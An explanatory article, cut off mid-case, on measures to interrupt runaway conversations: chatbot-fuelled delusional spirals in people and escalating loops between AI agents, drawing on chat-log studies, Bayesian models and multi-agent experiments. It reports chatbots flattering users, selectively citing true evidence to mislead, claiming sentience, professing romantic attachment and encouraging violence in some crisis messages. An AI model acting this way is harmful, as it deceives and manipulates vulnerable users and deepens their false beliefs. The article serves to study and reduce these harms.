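# Circuit breakers for runaway conversations between people and chatbots and between AI agents

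## What a runaway conversation is and where it can be interrupted

A runaway loop is a conversation in which each party's turn raises the intensity or certainty of the other's next turn. It can form between a person and a chatbot or between two AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through many steps and exchanges messages with people or other programs. A runaway loop in which a person grows confident of a false belief is called a delusional spiral. A circuit breaker is any measure meant to weaken or stop a runaway loop.

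Public concern began with conversations between people and chatbots. In November 2025 two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with allegations that included delusions and suicide. A month later 42 US state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*). Much the same mechanism operates when AI agents talk to each other, except that no person's beliefs are involved.

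### Why a conversation can feed on itself

A language model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request for text as independent and stateless, so to continue a conversation, a program adds the model's previous reply to the input and sends everything again. The text the model reads before writing its next turn is called its context. It includes the person's messages, the model's earlier replies, and any instructions and notes the product adds without showing them to the person.

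Anthropic's flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens (fragments of words) in context, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to the company's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. When the space runs out, a chat product may drop the oldest text first, as Anthropic's technical documentation notes. It may instead replace the conversation history with a summary written by the model, which Anthropic calls compaction.

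An error or a piece of flattery in the fifth reply becomes part of the input for the sixth and every later reply until something removes it. Nothing in the text marks which of the model's earlier claims were true and which it made up to please someone.

Memory extends this across conversations. Products save notes from one chat and insert them at the start of another. OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming* describes a background process that writes such notes from many past chats without any request from the user. Starting a new chat therefore does not always remove the earlier context, and OpenAI's help pages warn that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it.

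This would matter little if models pushed back, but they tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they agree with, validate or flatter whoever they are talking to. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, trace sycophancy to a common stage of training, in which people score sample replies and developers adjust the model towards the replies with high scores. Raters, like other people, enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, so they give validation high scores whether or not it is accurate. This is probably not the whole explanation. Ko and Geiping (2026) point out in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that sycophancy also appears in models whose training relied on written principles.

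### One example from each setting

A person brings an unusual or grandiose idea to a chatbot, which affirms it or helps build it up, and the person returns with a bolder version. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) stresses that such exchanges lack the pushback a friend or therapist would normally give. Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people, one of whom discussed supposed new discoveries in mathematics and physics with a chatbot and later tried to found a church.

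In the agent example, which involves no person and no delusion, Anthropic let two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, and they drifted into mutual thanks and then into spiritual language. *Claude Finds God*, an interview with two Anthropic researchers, Bowman and Fish, opens with a sample: "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn". One proposed explanation, which Ko and Geiping report without endorsing, is that each copy replies slightly more warmly than its partner did and the small increases compound.

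Self-play is a conversation between two copies of one model, and mixed play is a conversation between two different models. An attractor is a style or subject that a model's long conversations settle into from many different starting points. "Attractor" refers to where a conversation ends up, which can be harmless, while "runaway loop" refers to the escalation. Not all models settle in the same place. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran self-play with seven models and found that four reached the spiritual state within the first half of the dialogue, while the other three mostly stayed out of it.

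### Coupling, accumulated state and duration

A measure can act on three properties of a loop. Coupling is how strongly one party's turn influences the other's next turn. Accumulated state is what the loop carries forward: the text in the context, the stored memory, and the person's beliefs. Duration is the number of turns.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, give some idea of how the first two compare in size. They used a language model to label about 390,000 messages from 19 people who had gone through delusional episodes, marking whether each message endorsed a delusion. In their statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds that the next one will also endorse a delusion, and this influence decays over time. The influence builds up if delusional messages arrive faster than it decays, and the loop dies down if they arrive more slowly.

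The study estimated four pathways of influence: person to chatbot, chatbot to person, and each party on its own later messages. The person's immediate influence on the chatbot was by far the strongest, with a coefficient of 5.68 compared with 1.25 in the other direction, but its half-life was less than half a turn. The chatbot's influence on itself had a half-life of about two and a half turns. Averaged over the conversations, that self-influence was 1.09 on the log-odds scale, which roughly triples the odds of a delusional message. No other pathway averaged more than 0.39.

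If the estimate is right, the chatbot's own earlier replies account for a good part of what sustains a delusional spiral. Even if the model abruptly stopped flattering the user, its past endorsements would still be in its context. I would put moderate weight on this at most, because the analysis shows that one kind of message predicts another but doesn't establish cause. A conversation that stayed on one subject for an hour would produce some of the same persistence.

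### The seven measures and where each one enters

The table lists the measures that companies and researchers have built or proposed. The last column shows what each measure is designed to act on, not what it achieves.

| Measure | Where it enters the loop | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | On the person's screen, between the model's reply and the next message | Duration, if the person stops |
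| Length limit | Between turns, where the program refuses to run another | Duration |
| Context reset | Just before the model reads its context | Accumulated state on the model's side |
| Model-initiated ending | In place of the model's next reply | Duration |
| Outside evidence | In the context, next to the conversation | Coupling: the reply depends on more than the other party's last turn |
| Added third party | As an extra speaker between the existing turns | Coupling between the original two |
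| Training against sycophancy | In the model itself, before any conversation starts | Coupling from the other party to the model |

The simplest length limit is a turn cap, a fixed maximum number of turns in a conversation or steps in an agent's run. A model can end a conversation by calling an exit tool, a function that the developer provides. "Outside evidence" can be anything from a trusted document to a running measurement of the conversation. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tested such a measurement by giving the model a score for delusion-related language at every turn.

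A context reset means deleting, cutting or rewriting the context, not asking the model to ignore what came before. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, pressed seven models towards wrong answers on two sets of multiple-choice questions, then tried to undo the effect. With the history still in place, retractions, stronger instructions and requests to double-check restored normal behaviour in only two or three of the 14 pairings of model and question set. Removing the history restored it in all 14.

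The categories overlap somewhat. A reminder to take a break can do more than shorten the session, because the person may talk to a friend and come back less sure. The effect of length limits has also changed. According to Anthropic's tutorial, users in the early days of AI chat had to start over when they hit the limit, so the limit reset the context, though nobody designed it to. Compaction now lets the conversation continue from a summary, and whether the summary keeps the false belief depends on how the model writes it.

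### What happens when the conversation resumes

Suppose, for illustration, that each turn multiplies the intensity of a conversation by 1.1. After 20 turns, the intensity is 6.7 times its starting level. A turn cap that ends the conversation there doesn't lower the intensity, so it keeps rising from 6.7 if the parties resume the next day. A full reset returns it to 1, but another 20 turns bring it back to 6.7. If a measure instead lowers the multiplier to 0.9, the intensity falls from 6.7 to below its starting level within 19 turns, without any interruption.

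By this arithmetic, a turn limit is enough only if the conversation never resumes, and a reset is enough only if each new conversation stays short. In real conversations the multiplier isn't constant, and the strength of the push may depend on what has accumulated.

No reset is complete when one side of the conversation is a person. The program can clear the context and delete the memory, but the person still holds the belief and can restate it in the first message of the next conversation. In Moore and colleagues' study, a chatbot gave one participant a ritual text to preserve its personality, and the participant pasted it into one new conversation after another. Two agents are easier to reset. An operator who deletes both contexts and all stored notes removes everything the loop carried forward, leaving only the models' built-in tendencies to restart it.

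### The other meaning of "circuit breaker"

In AI safety, "circuit breaker" also names a training method unrelated to the length or direction of a conversation. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) alter a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers inside the network from which it produces text. Their training turns the patterns that lead to harmful output at right angles to their original direction and keeps the patterns behind ordinary text in place. This disrupts the retrained model when it starts a harmful reply. In a small model, Llama-3-8B, the average success rate of a range of attacks fell from 38.1% to 3.8%.

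That method targets single harmful replies, mostly under deliberate attack. A delusional spiral can build up from replies that each look harmless alone, so a model trained this way could presumably still contribute to one.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models represent the two parties with equations or idealised reasoners. They can show what follows from their assumptions, such as that a measure must fail, but not whether real people or chatbots satisfy those assumptions.

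Chat logs record real people over thousands of messages, but the people studied may not be representative. Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm, many of them through a support group, and left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the remaining 19 cannot show how common spirals are. Markers of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbot messages in these logs. However, the researchers did not design their categories to tell delusional conversations from ordinary ones, so this figure alone does not show that sycophancy caused the delusions. Mehta and colleagues note that the experiment that would settle cause and effect, steering people into delusion with one chatbot and not with another, is unethical.

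Controlled tests on models avoid that problem by leaving the person out. A replay test gives a model an existing transcript and scores its next reply, without feeding that reply back into the conversation. *DelusionEval* (2026) takes its transcripts from real conversations, as do only two of the 12 evaluations in its own comparison. Replay is useful for testing whether a model can recover from a bad history. But because the person's messages are already written, the test measures how the conversation affects the model and not how the model's reply would affect the person.

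Researchers can replace the human user with a model instructed to play a person. Dohnány and colleagues ran over 300 ten-turn conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot, and each side's paranoia raised the other's. They had also told the chatbot copy how to behave, and in some runs to reinforce paranoia, so their instructions produced part of the effect. They concede that simulated users reveal little about how human minds respond.

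Experiments with agents do not have this gap, because the models are the real participants. Researchers can rerun a conversation from the same opening, swap one partner and compare the endings, as Ko and Geiping did with 20-turn debates on 20 topics. It is uncertain how far the results apply to agents with a job to finish, and they apply to people only by analogy.

Trials with people are the only direct way to learn whether a reminder or a limit changes what someone goes on to believe or do. For ethical reasons, these trials can study only milder outcomes than the ones that prompted the lawsuits. Deployed products show that a measure is practical for very large numbers of users, but their usage figures do not show that the measure changed anything unless the company withheld it from a comparison group.

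## What formal models predict for each measure

A single growth rate per turn cannot show which party a measure acts on, but a pair of equations can. Let u be the intensity of a user's messages and b the intensity of the chatbot's. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each turn changes them like this:

- u' = 0.9u + 0.2b
- b' = 0.3u + 0.8b

Each turn, the user keeps 90% of their own intensity and picks up 20% of the chatbot's, while the chatbot keeps 80% of its own and picks up 30% of the user's. The percentages kept represent accumulated state, and the percentages picked up represent coupling. If both intensities start at 1, they grow 10% a turn, reaching 1.1 after one turn and 1.21 after two.

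The weighted sum 0.6u + 0.4b grows by exactly 10% a turn from any starting point, so it can serve as the loop's overall level. The table shows the effect of six measures on a loop in which u and b both equal 1.

| Measure | What changes | Immediate effect on the level | Growth per turn afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn cap | Nothing, except that the conversation stops | None | 10% once it resumes |
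| Break in which the user calms down by half | u falls to 0.5 | Falls to 0.7, a delay of just under four turns | 10% |
| Reset of the chatbot's context | b falls to 0 | Falls to 0.6, a delay of just over five turns | 10% |
| Chatbot responds half as strongly to the user | 0.3 becomes 0.15 | None | 3% |
| Both respond half as strongly to each other | 0.3 becomes 0.15 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 | None | Minus 2% |
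| Reset of both sides (two agents only) | u and b fall to 0 | Falls to 0 | None until something restarts the loop, then 10% |

A reset lowers the chatbot's intensity only briefly, because the user's messages raise it again. It climbs from 0 to 0.30, 0.51, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.92 over the next five turns, and by then the user's intensity is back to about 1. Repeating the reset every five turns would keep the loop's intensity roughly level, but with a reset every six turns it would grow.

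Weakening the coupling stops the loop only if the product of the two coupling terms falls below the product of the shares that each party loses per turn, here 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The coupling product starts at 0.06. Halving the chatbot's response lowers it to 0.03, which is still too high, while halving both responses lowers it to 0.015, which is enough. Training against sycophancy could stop this loop without any change in the user's response, but it would have to cut the chatbot's response by more than two-thirds.

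Timing matters more for outside evidence. If that evidence lowers the user's intensity by 0.25 each turn, the loop shrinks when its level is below 1.5 and grows when it is above, so evidence that would reverse the loop early on can fail later.

After both sides are reset, the agents' next task will probably supply some new starting intensity. If that is 1% of the old level, the loop takes about 48 turns to return to the old level.

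### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

Intensity in these equations rises without limit, but a person's confidence cannot exceed certainty. The equations also don't represent truth. Kartik Chandra and three co-authors addressed both points in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (February 2026). They asked whether flattery could mislead even an ideal reasoner, someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

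The user in their simulation is unsure about one yes-or-no fact, H. In their example, H = 1 means that vaccines are safe and H = 0 means that they are dangerous, and H = 1 is true throughout. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% confident that H = 0, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately collects some data points about H.
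3. The chatbot picks a reply. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives whichever reply will most raise her confidence in the opinion she just voiced, true or not. Otherwise it reports one of its data points at random.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The trade publication PPC Land lists the settings. The user starts at 50% confidence, and the chatbot collects two data points per round. Each data point favours H = 1 with probability 3/5 if H = 1 and 2/5 if not. Each conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and co-authors ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user's confidence in the false belief passed 99% at any point.

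With these settings, each report in favour of H = 0 multiplies the odds she gives it by 1.5, so her confidence in it rises from 50% to 60%, then 69%, then 77%. It passes 99% once reports for the false belief outnumber reports against it by 12.

An impartial chatbot (π = 0) almost never produced a catastrophic spiral, though misleading data occasionally caused one by chance. At π = 1, about half the conversations ended in one. The chatbot then only repeats what the user says, so she learns nothing about the world and is equally likely to become certain of either answer. Even at π = 0.1, the rate was significantly higher than at π = 0.

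To separate the effect of flattery from that of error, Chandra and co-authors also ran a chatbot that made things up as often as the flattering one, but at random, without regard to the user's opinion. It too caused spirals, but fewer than the flattering chatbot at every value of π above zero. Random errors partly cancel out, whereas flattering ones all push the user toward what they already lean toward believing.

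### How selected truths mislead

An obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from lying. Chandra and co-authors modelled this as a chatbot that may report only data points it collected but may choose which one to report. A chatbot that looks up sources and cites them accurately, but whose training rewards pleasing the user, would behave much like this.

In a round where H = 1 is true and the user voices H = 0, each data point supports her with probability 0.4. An impartial chatbot therefore shows her evidence against the truth 40% of the time. The truthful sycophant chooses between two data points and needs only one that supports her. Neither supports her with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so it shows her evidence against the truth 64% of the time without saying anything false.

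If she voices H = 1 instead, the same chatbot shows evidence against the truth only 16% of the time. At 50% confidence she voices each opinion equally often, and the average of 64% and 16% is 40%, the same as the impartial rate. The truthful sycophant therefore has no overall bias towards falsehood at the start, but one appears as her belief moves. Once she is more than about 71% confident in H = 0, most of what a constantly flattering but truthful chatbot shows her will support it. Three unlucky reports at the beginning are enough to take her past that point.

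By the same arithmetic, if the truthful chatbot flatters in fewer than about 42% of rounds (π < 0.42), the evidence favours the truth on average, even for a user who is already convinced of the falsehood. Below that limit, spirals depend on chance as well as flattery. In the simulations, restricting the chatbot to true statements cut the rate of spirals substantially, but the rate remained significantly above the baseline even at π = 0.1.

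Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, independently reached a similar conclusion without limiting the user to two hypotheses. In their model, the chatbot draws its examples from the hypothesis the user has just stated, and the user treats them as samples of the real world. They prove that each user then grows more confident in their own guess, while the average belief in each hypothesis across users does not change.

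An experiment tested this on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to find the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In one version, GPT-5.1-Chat supplied further sequences that fitted both the rule and the participant's guess, so someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12. Only 8.4% of these participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. Participants did no better when GPT-5.1-Chat had no instruction on how to choose sequences, with 5.9% finding the rule.

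Deliberately contradicting people's guesses produced a discovery rate of 14.1%, not clearly better than confirming them. Unselected evidence did best, which suggests that a chatbot should stop choosing examples in response to the user's opinion but need not argue the opposite side. The puzzle took about five minutes and participants had no attachment to their guesses, so the result supports the mechanism but is limited evidence about how strong it would be in a months-long delusion.

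### Warning the user

The second remedy in Chandra and co-authors' paper is to tell users that chatbots flatter. In their model, a warned user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it does so. She initially treats every value of π as equally likely, then updates her beliefs about both H and π after each reply. If the chatbot keeps agreeing with her, she concludes that it is sycophantic and gives its reports less weight.

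Warning users worked better than restricting the chatbot to the truth. PPC Land notes that the paper's chart of spiral rates for warned users runs only to 0.015, compared with 0.6 for unwarned ones. The rate for warned users still stayed significantly above the baseline for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. Above 0.6 it declined, because constant flattery is easy to spot. But a warned user who spots it learns little, because she has no reliable source left and stays near 50%.

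When the two remedies were combined, spirals remained more common than the baseline for π of 0.2 and above, and the truthful chatbot misled warned users more often than the one that invented its evidence. Chandra and co-authors suggest that selected evidence is harder to detect than invented evidence. The settings above support this. When a user voices both opinions equally often, an impartial chatbot supports her 50% of the time, one that always flatters her and invents evidence does so 100% of the time, and one that always flatters her but tells the truth does so 74% of the time. Over a few dozen rounds, 74% is much harder to distinguish from chance than 100%.

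A truthful sycophantic chatbot is safer than one that makes things up if users have not been warned about sycophancy, but more dangerous if they have. Developers who add both citations and a notice about sycophancy should therefore not assume that the benefits will add up. With a warned user, both kinds of chatbot are still far safer than a sycophantic chatbot that makes things up is with an unwarned user.

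### How much depends on the assumptions

The simulated user is an upper bound on human reasoning, so if she can spiral, irrationality is not necessary for spiraling. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* points out that the simulation does not show how often real people spiral. Chandra and co-authors chose plausible but otherwise arbitrary numbers. They report that a stronger initial belief in the truth, or a stricter threshold than 99%, lowers all the rates but keeps their order.

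The value of π for real chatbots is also uncertain. Chandra and co-authors put it at roughly 50% to 70%, based on measurements that Fanous and colleagues made in 2025. According to Batista and Griffiths' summary of that work, models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. If the second figure is the better guide to π, a truthful chatbot would fall well below the 42% limit. It is also a simplification to treat π as fixed. A chatbot that flattered in 30% of rounds early on and 60% later would cross the limit partway through, so an average over the whole conversation would understate the danger.

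The modelled user has no outside sources, which leaves her worse off than most people. If she also sees one honest, randomly chosen data point per round from elsewhere, her tipping point with the constantly flattering but truthful chatbot rises from 71% confidence to about 92%. With two per round, the evidence favours the truth however convinced she is. With a chatbot that always invents support for her, she would need more than five per round to get the same result. Outside evidence and a restriction to true statements therefore strengthen each other, at least for an unwarned user.

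The simulated user never forgets, so a report from round 1 counts as much in round 100. If she lost a tenth of her confidence each round (measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds), even constant agreement could raise it only to about 98%, and she would never meet the definition of a catastrophic spiral. But real people might well forget the evidence and keep the conclusion, in which case the original assumption is closer to the truth.

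The simulated chatbot, by contrast, has no memory, and only the user carries anything over from earlier rounds. The chatbot's reply depends on the user's latest opinion and on fresh data, so a context reset changes nothing. In estimates from real chat logs, however, the chatbot's own earlier messages sustain a good part of the spiral. The simulation is therefore no evidence against resets, because it was built without the memory that a reset would clear. A cap of 11 rounds would prevent every catastrophic spiral in an unwarned user's first conversation, since her belief needs at least 12 rounds to reach 99%, but she would start the next conversation with the belief she had already formed.

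### When evidence can reverse a belief

A continuous version of the same idea allows outside evidence to counter the delusion. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) describes a user's belief by its log-odds, which are zero at 50% confidence and positive when she leans towards the delusion. Her scepticism pulls the belief back towards its resting point. The chatbot's feedback pushes it away, with a strength equal to how strongly the chatbot echoes her multiplied by how susceptible she is to flattery.

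Below a critical feedback strength, a user with no initial leaning returns to 50% confidence after any disturbance. Above it, 50% becomes unstable and she moves to one of two confident states, one delusional and one accurate. In Ghosh and colleagues' symmetric case, the critical strength is 1, and at a strength of 2 her confidence levels off at about 90% instead of growing without limit. As in the two-line example, the outcome depends on the product of a chatbot factor and a user factor, so either party can weaken the loop.

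Honest evidence adds a steady pull towards the accurate view, equal to the quality of the source multiplied by the weight the user gives it. If the pull is strong enough, the delusional state disappears and the user's belief moves to the accurate side. Solving the model's equation for the same settings gives a required pull of 0.33 when the feedback strength is 1.5 and 0.90 when it is 2, so raising the feedback by a third nearly triples the pull needed. The belief then stays on the accurate side even if the evidence stops, because the same flattery now reinforces the accurate view.

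Ghosh and colleagues model the evidence a sycophantic chatbot selects as favoring whatever the user already believes, so it adds to the feedback loop. The more the user trusts citations, the stronger the loop becomes. The remedy they propose, highly trusted sources, therefore needs someone other than the chatbot to choose the sources. They also suggest that users start several separate conversations from a neutral position, each with a slightly different leaning, and see whether the chatbot supports contradictory conclusions.

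They are more optimistic about warnings than Chandra and co-authors, but only because they assume that an informed user's susceptibility to flattery is about zero, so the loop cannot start. In Chandra and co-authors' model, the user has to work out from the replies how far to trust the chatbot, and she sometimes gets it wrong. I find this model more convincing because it doesn't assume that a warning makes people immune, which is the question at issue.

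### Two or more agents

*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) models how two agents come to agree. The researchers gave two copies of a language model opposing personas and had them argue for ten rounds over a choice between two options. They then treated the pair as either agreeing or disagreeing, with a fixed probability of switching each turn.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disagreeing pair comes to agree with probability 20% per turn and an agreeing pair splits with probability 5%. In the long run, 80% of pairs agree, wherever they started. If all pairs start out disagreeing, a three-turn cap stops the process with 46% in agreement, and the share continues towards 80% if the conversations resume. A measure that raised the chance of splitting to 20% would lower the long-run share to 50%.

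Across three open models and five sets of questions, this description predicted the share of agreeing pairs at each turn with an average error of about 7 percentage points. Assuming a constant share gave an error of 12 points, and letting the chance of switching depend on the last two turns improved the fit only slightly. The description fits large groups of conversations but is little help in predicting a single one. Agreement also doesn't imply escalation, since two agents can agree on a moderate answer and stay there.

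Influences outside the conversation may partly drive agents. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had groups of three agents discuss medical diagnoses. In the classical equations for group opinion, each member moves towards an average of the others' views, so nobody can end up more extreme than the most extreme starting view. Some groups exceeded that limit, becoming more confident of the correct diagnosis than any member had been at the start.

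Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden anchor, a belief built into the model that pulls its opinion toward that belief every round, whatever the other agents say. On conversations not used for fitting, the anchor equation explained 44% of the variation in how Llama-3.1-70B's opinions moved, compared with about 5% for averaging. It did no better than averaging for Qwen3-32B and much worse for gpt-oss-20b. If a model has an anchor, clearing every agent's context doesn't remove it, and a conversation that starts with moderate opinions may still end with extreme ones.

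Formal models differ on whether it helps to include an agent unlike the others in the group. *Debate or Vote* (2025) treats each agent as a Bayesian who counts the others' answers as evidence. It proves that, under its assumptions, the expected belief in the right answer does not change from round to round. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) adds that diverse agents improve the group's starting odds but do not change how the expected belief behaves between rounds. Giving more weight to confident answers does change it, provided that more confident answers are more likely to be right.

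*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) borrows equations that physicists use for magnets to model a group in which each agent tends to align with the rest. The result depends on the ratio of conformity to randomness. A slight shared bias stays slight below a ratio of 1, the tipping point, and grows into a biased consensus above it. With a bias of 0.05 in the equation, a ratio of 0.5 leaves about 55% of agents on the favoured side, while a ratio of 1.5 puts about 94% there. Differences between agents blur the tipping point and suppress the biased consensus, as does more randomness in how the models pick their words. This randomness is easy to adjust in models, but it can't be adjusted in people.

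The two results are compatible if they describe different quantities. *Debate or Vote* concerns the average over many debates, and Okawa's equation concerns whether a group tips. The average can stay constant while each debate moves to one extreme or the other, as individual users do in Batista and Griffiths' proof. Tipping matters more for a runaway loop, so a test of mixed groups that reports only average accuracy could miss the benefit of mixing.

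## Case reports and chat logs: how spirals grew and what ended them

Chat logs can show the effect of a chatbot's own earlier replies, which Chandra and co-authors' simulation left out. Mehta and colleagues labelled 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who had delusional episodes. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, compared with 15.3% of the people's messages.

### Four pathways of influence

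The table shows the estimated strength and half-life of each of the four pathways in the researchers' equation, in which a message's influence shrinks by a fixed proportion every turn. The two columns of odds are calculated from those estimates.

| Pathway | Coefficient | Half-life in turns | Odds after one delusional message, at the next turn | Odds three turns later | Average contribution (log-odds) |
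|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.01 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to person | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.04 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to its own later replies | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 1.5 | 1.09 |
| Person to their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.4 | 0.39 |

A delusional message from the person multiplies the odds of a delusional reply by about 3.5, and three turns later almost nothing remains of the effect. The coefficient of 5.68 suggests a much larger influence, but the equation applies one turn of decay before a message has any effect. The chatbot's influence on its own replies starts lower but lasts longer, so the effects of successive replies add up. This self-influence had raised the odds of a delusion at least 7.4-fold in about a quarter of chatbot messages, while the person's self-influence reached that level in under 3% of theirs. Mehta and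 colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that the person sets spinning and that then keeps the delusion going.

The researchers tested whether the chatbots influenced these people or merely echoed delusions that would have developed anyway. They removed the chatbot's influence on the person from the equation and fitted it again. The new version described the logs much less well, and the difference was far too large to be chance. This suggests the chatbots did more than echo, but an influence missing from the logs, such as worsening sleep, could still produce some of the same pattern.

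The language model's labels are another weak point. When Mehta and colleagues checked a sample against the majority view of three human raters, about a quarter of the chatbot messages and a third of the user messages that the model had marked as delusional were false alarms. The model read the three preceding messages before labelling each one, so a delusional message may have made the next few look delusional too, which would exaggerate influence over short gaps. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was nearly always GPT-4o, so the half-lives may not hold for newer models.

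### What the estimates imply for each measure

Mehta and colleagues tested none of the seven measures, so what follows is inference from their equation. With the average estimates, if a chatbot has endorsed a delusion in a long, unbroken run of replies, the influence of those replies alone would raise the chance that the next one does the same from 7% to about 81%, even if the person's recent messages contain nothing delusional. If the person continues without mentioning the delusion, the chance would take roughly ten more replies to fall to 50%.

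A break doesn't speed this up, because influence in the equation fades with each turn rather than with time. A person who returns to the same conversation after a night's sleep finds the chatbot still at 81%. This matches how chatbots work, since the transcript doesn't change overnight. The person may well have changed, but the equation ignores the time between messages, so it can't show whether sleep or a walk helps. The case for break reminders therefore has to rest on their effect on the person.

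A context reset would return the chatbot to 7% at once. That figure follows partly from the equation, which sets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation. The equation cannot measure how much of a delusion comes back through stored memory or text the person pastes in.

The effect of a turn cap or a model-initiated ending depends on where the person goes next. It works like a reset if they open an empty conversation, and like a break if they can reopen the old one. A cap would not affect most conversations, but even a generous one would affect those containing most of the messages. Moore and colleagues, who studied the same group's logs, found a median of 14 messages per conversation, while the average works out at 82. The shorter half of the conversations therefore contains at most about 9% of all the messages.

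Training against sycophancy most obviously targets the person's influence on the chatbot, which has the smallest average contribution of the estimated pathways. That average understates its importance, because an endorsement that the person triggers then influences the chatbot's later replies. Training a model only to be less responsive to the latest message would prevent some first endorsements but do little once the context contained a run of them. To recover, the model would also have to contradict its own earlier replies. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing for this kind of recovery, and researchers have since built a replay test, *DelusionEval*, from these logs.

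The equation does not estimate the effect of outside evidence or of adding a third party. It counts only endorsements of delusions, so it does not distinguish a reply that corrected the person from one on an unrelated topic.

### Which messages came before longer conversations

Moore and colleagues also estimated how many more messages followed different kinds of message, allowing for how far through the conversation each one came. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also continued for longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, misrepresented its abilities, or attributed grand significance to the person or their ideas. The chatbot attributed such significance in 37.5% of its messages.

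The researchers acknowledge that affection may keep people talking, or that people who are already talking for hours may become affectionate. The messages that came immediately afterwards are better evidence that the two sides' behavior is linked. Within three messages of a person expressing romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

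Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots not profess attachment to users or misrepresent their own sentience. This aim is narrower than removing sycophancy altogether and would be easier to check. It would also weaken the exchange itself, whatever its length, although the logs can't show by how much.

The chatbots did not reliably de-escalate crises. Participants expressed violent thoughts towards others in 82 messages. The chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%. Because many participants had repeated crises during their chats, Moore and colleagues doubt that showing a helpline number is enough. They suggest exploring having human crisis responders review flagged conversations and join them directly, which would add a third party who does not depend on the chatbot's earlier replies.

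### What 185 reports record about endings

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers outcomes in a larger collection of cases, though in less detail. It analysed 185 accounts that people sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. People described their own experience in 95 accounts, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90. Clinicians judged delusions to be clearly present in 102 accounts. The chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 59 of the 185 accounts and challenged them in three.

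The researchers did not code what ended each episode, but they did record some outcomes. Thirty-nine accounts mention a hospital admission, 30 describe ongoing symptoms, and eight describe recovery. Four of the accounts written by others report a death by suicide. One of the 19 people in the chat-log studies also died by suicide, while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

All eight recoveries appear in first-hand accounts. Relatives and others reported that the person had lost insight into their condition in 60% of cases, compared with 22% in first-hand accounts. People usually have to doubt a delusion before they report it as one, so first-hand accounts probably overstate how often people reason their way out. Relatives may be more likely to write during the episode, which would make recovery look rarer than it is.

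People who stopped early rarely appear in these collections. If a break reminder ended 90 out of 100 developing spirals within a week and the other ten people later joined a support group, a survey of that group would suggest that the reminder never works. The same bias could hide the benefit of a sceptical reply or a remark from a friend. Case reports can show that a measure failed for someone, or that something else came just before a recovery, but they can't show how often either works.

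Interviews give some detail about why people resist leaving. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such episodes. Many had begun with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intensive collaboration, and some came to treat the chatbot as an intellectual authority. The study's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), lists rejecting family members' concerns as one of the recurring themes. One participant intended to keep using chatbots because they were so useful for work, and a remedy that requires giving up chatbots altogether will not suit someone in that position.

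### The Allan Brooks case

The best-documented recovery involves a second chatbot. Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old entrepreneur in Ontario, began using ChatGPT in 2023 to draft emails and help with work, according to Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He used it as an ordinary tool for nearly two years. Then, for three weeks in the spring of 2025, ChatGPT convinced him he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory, according to Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026).

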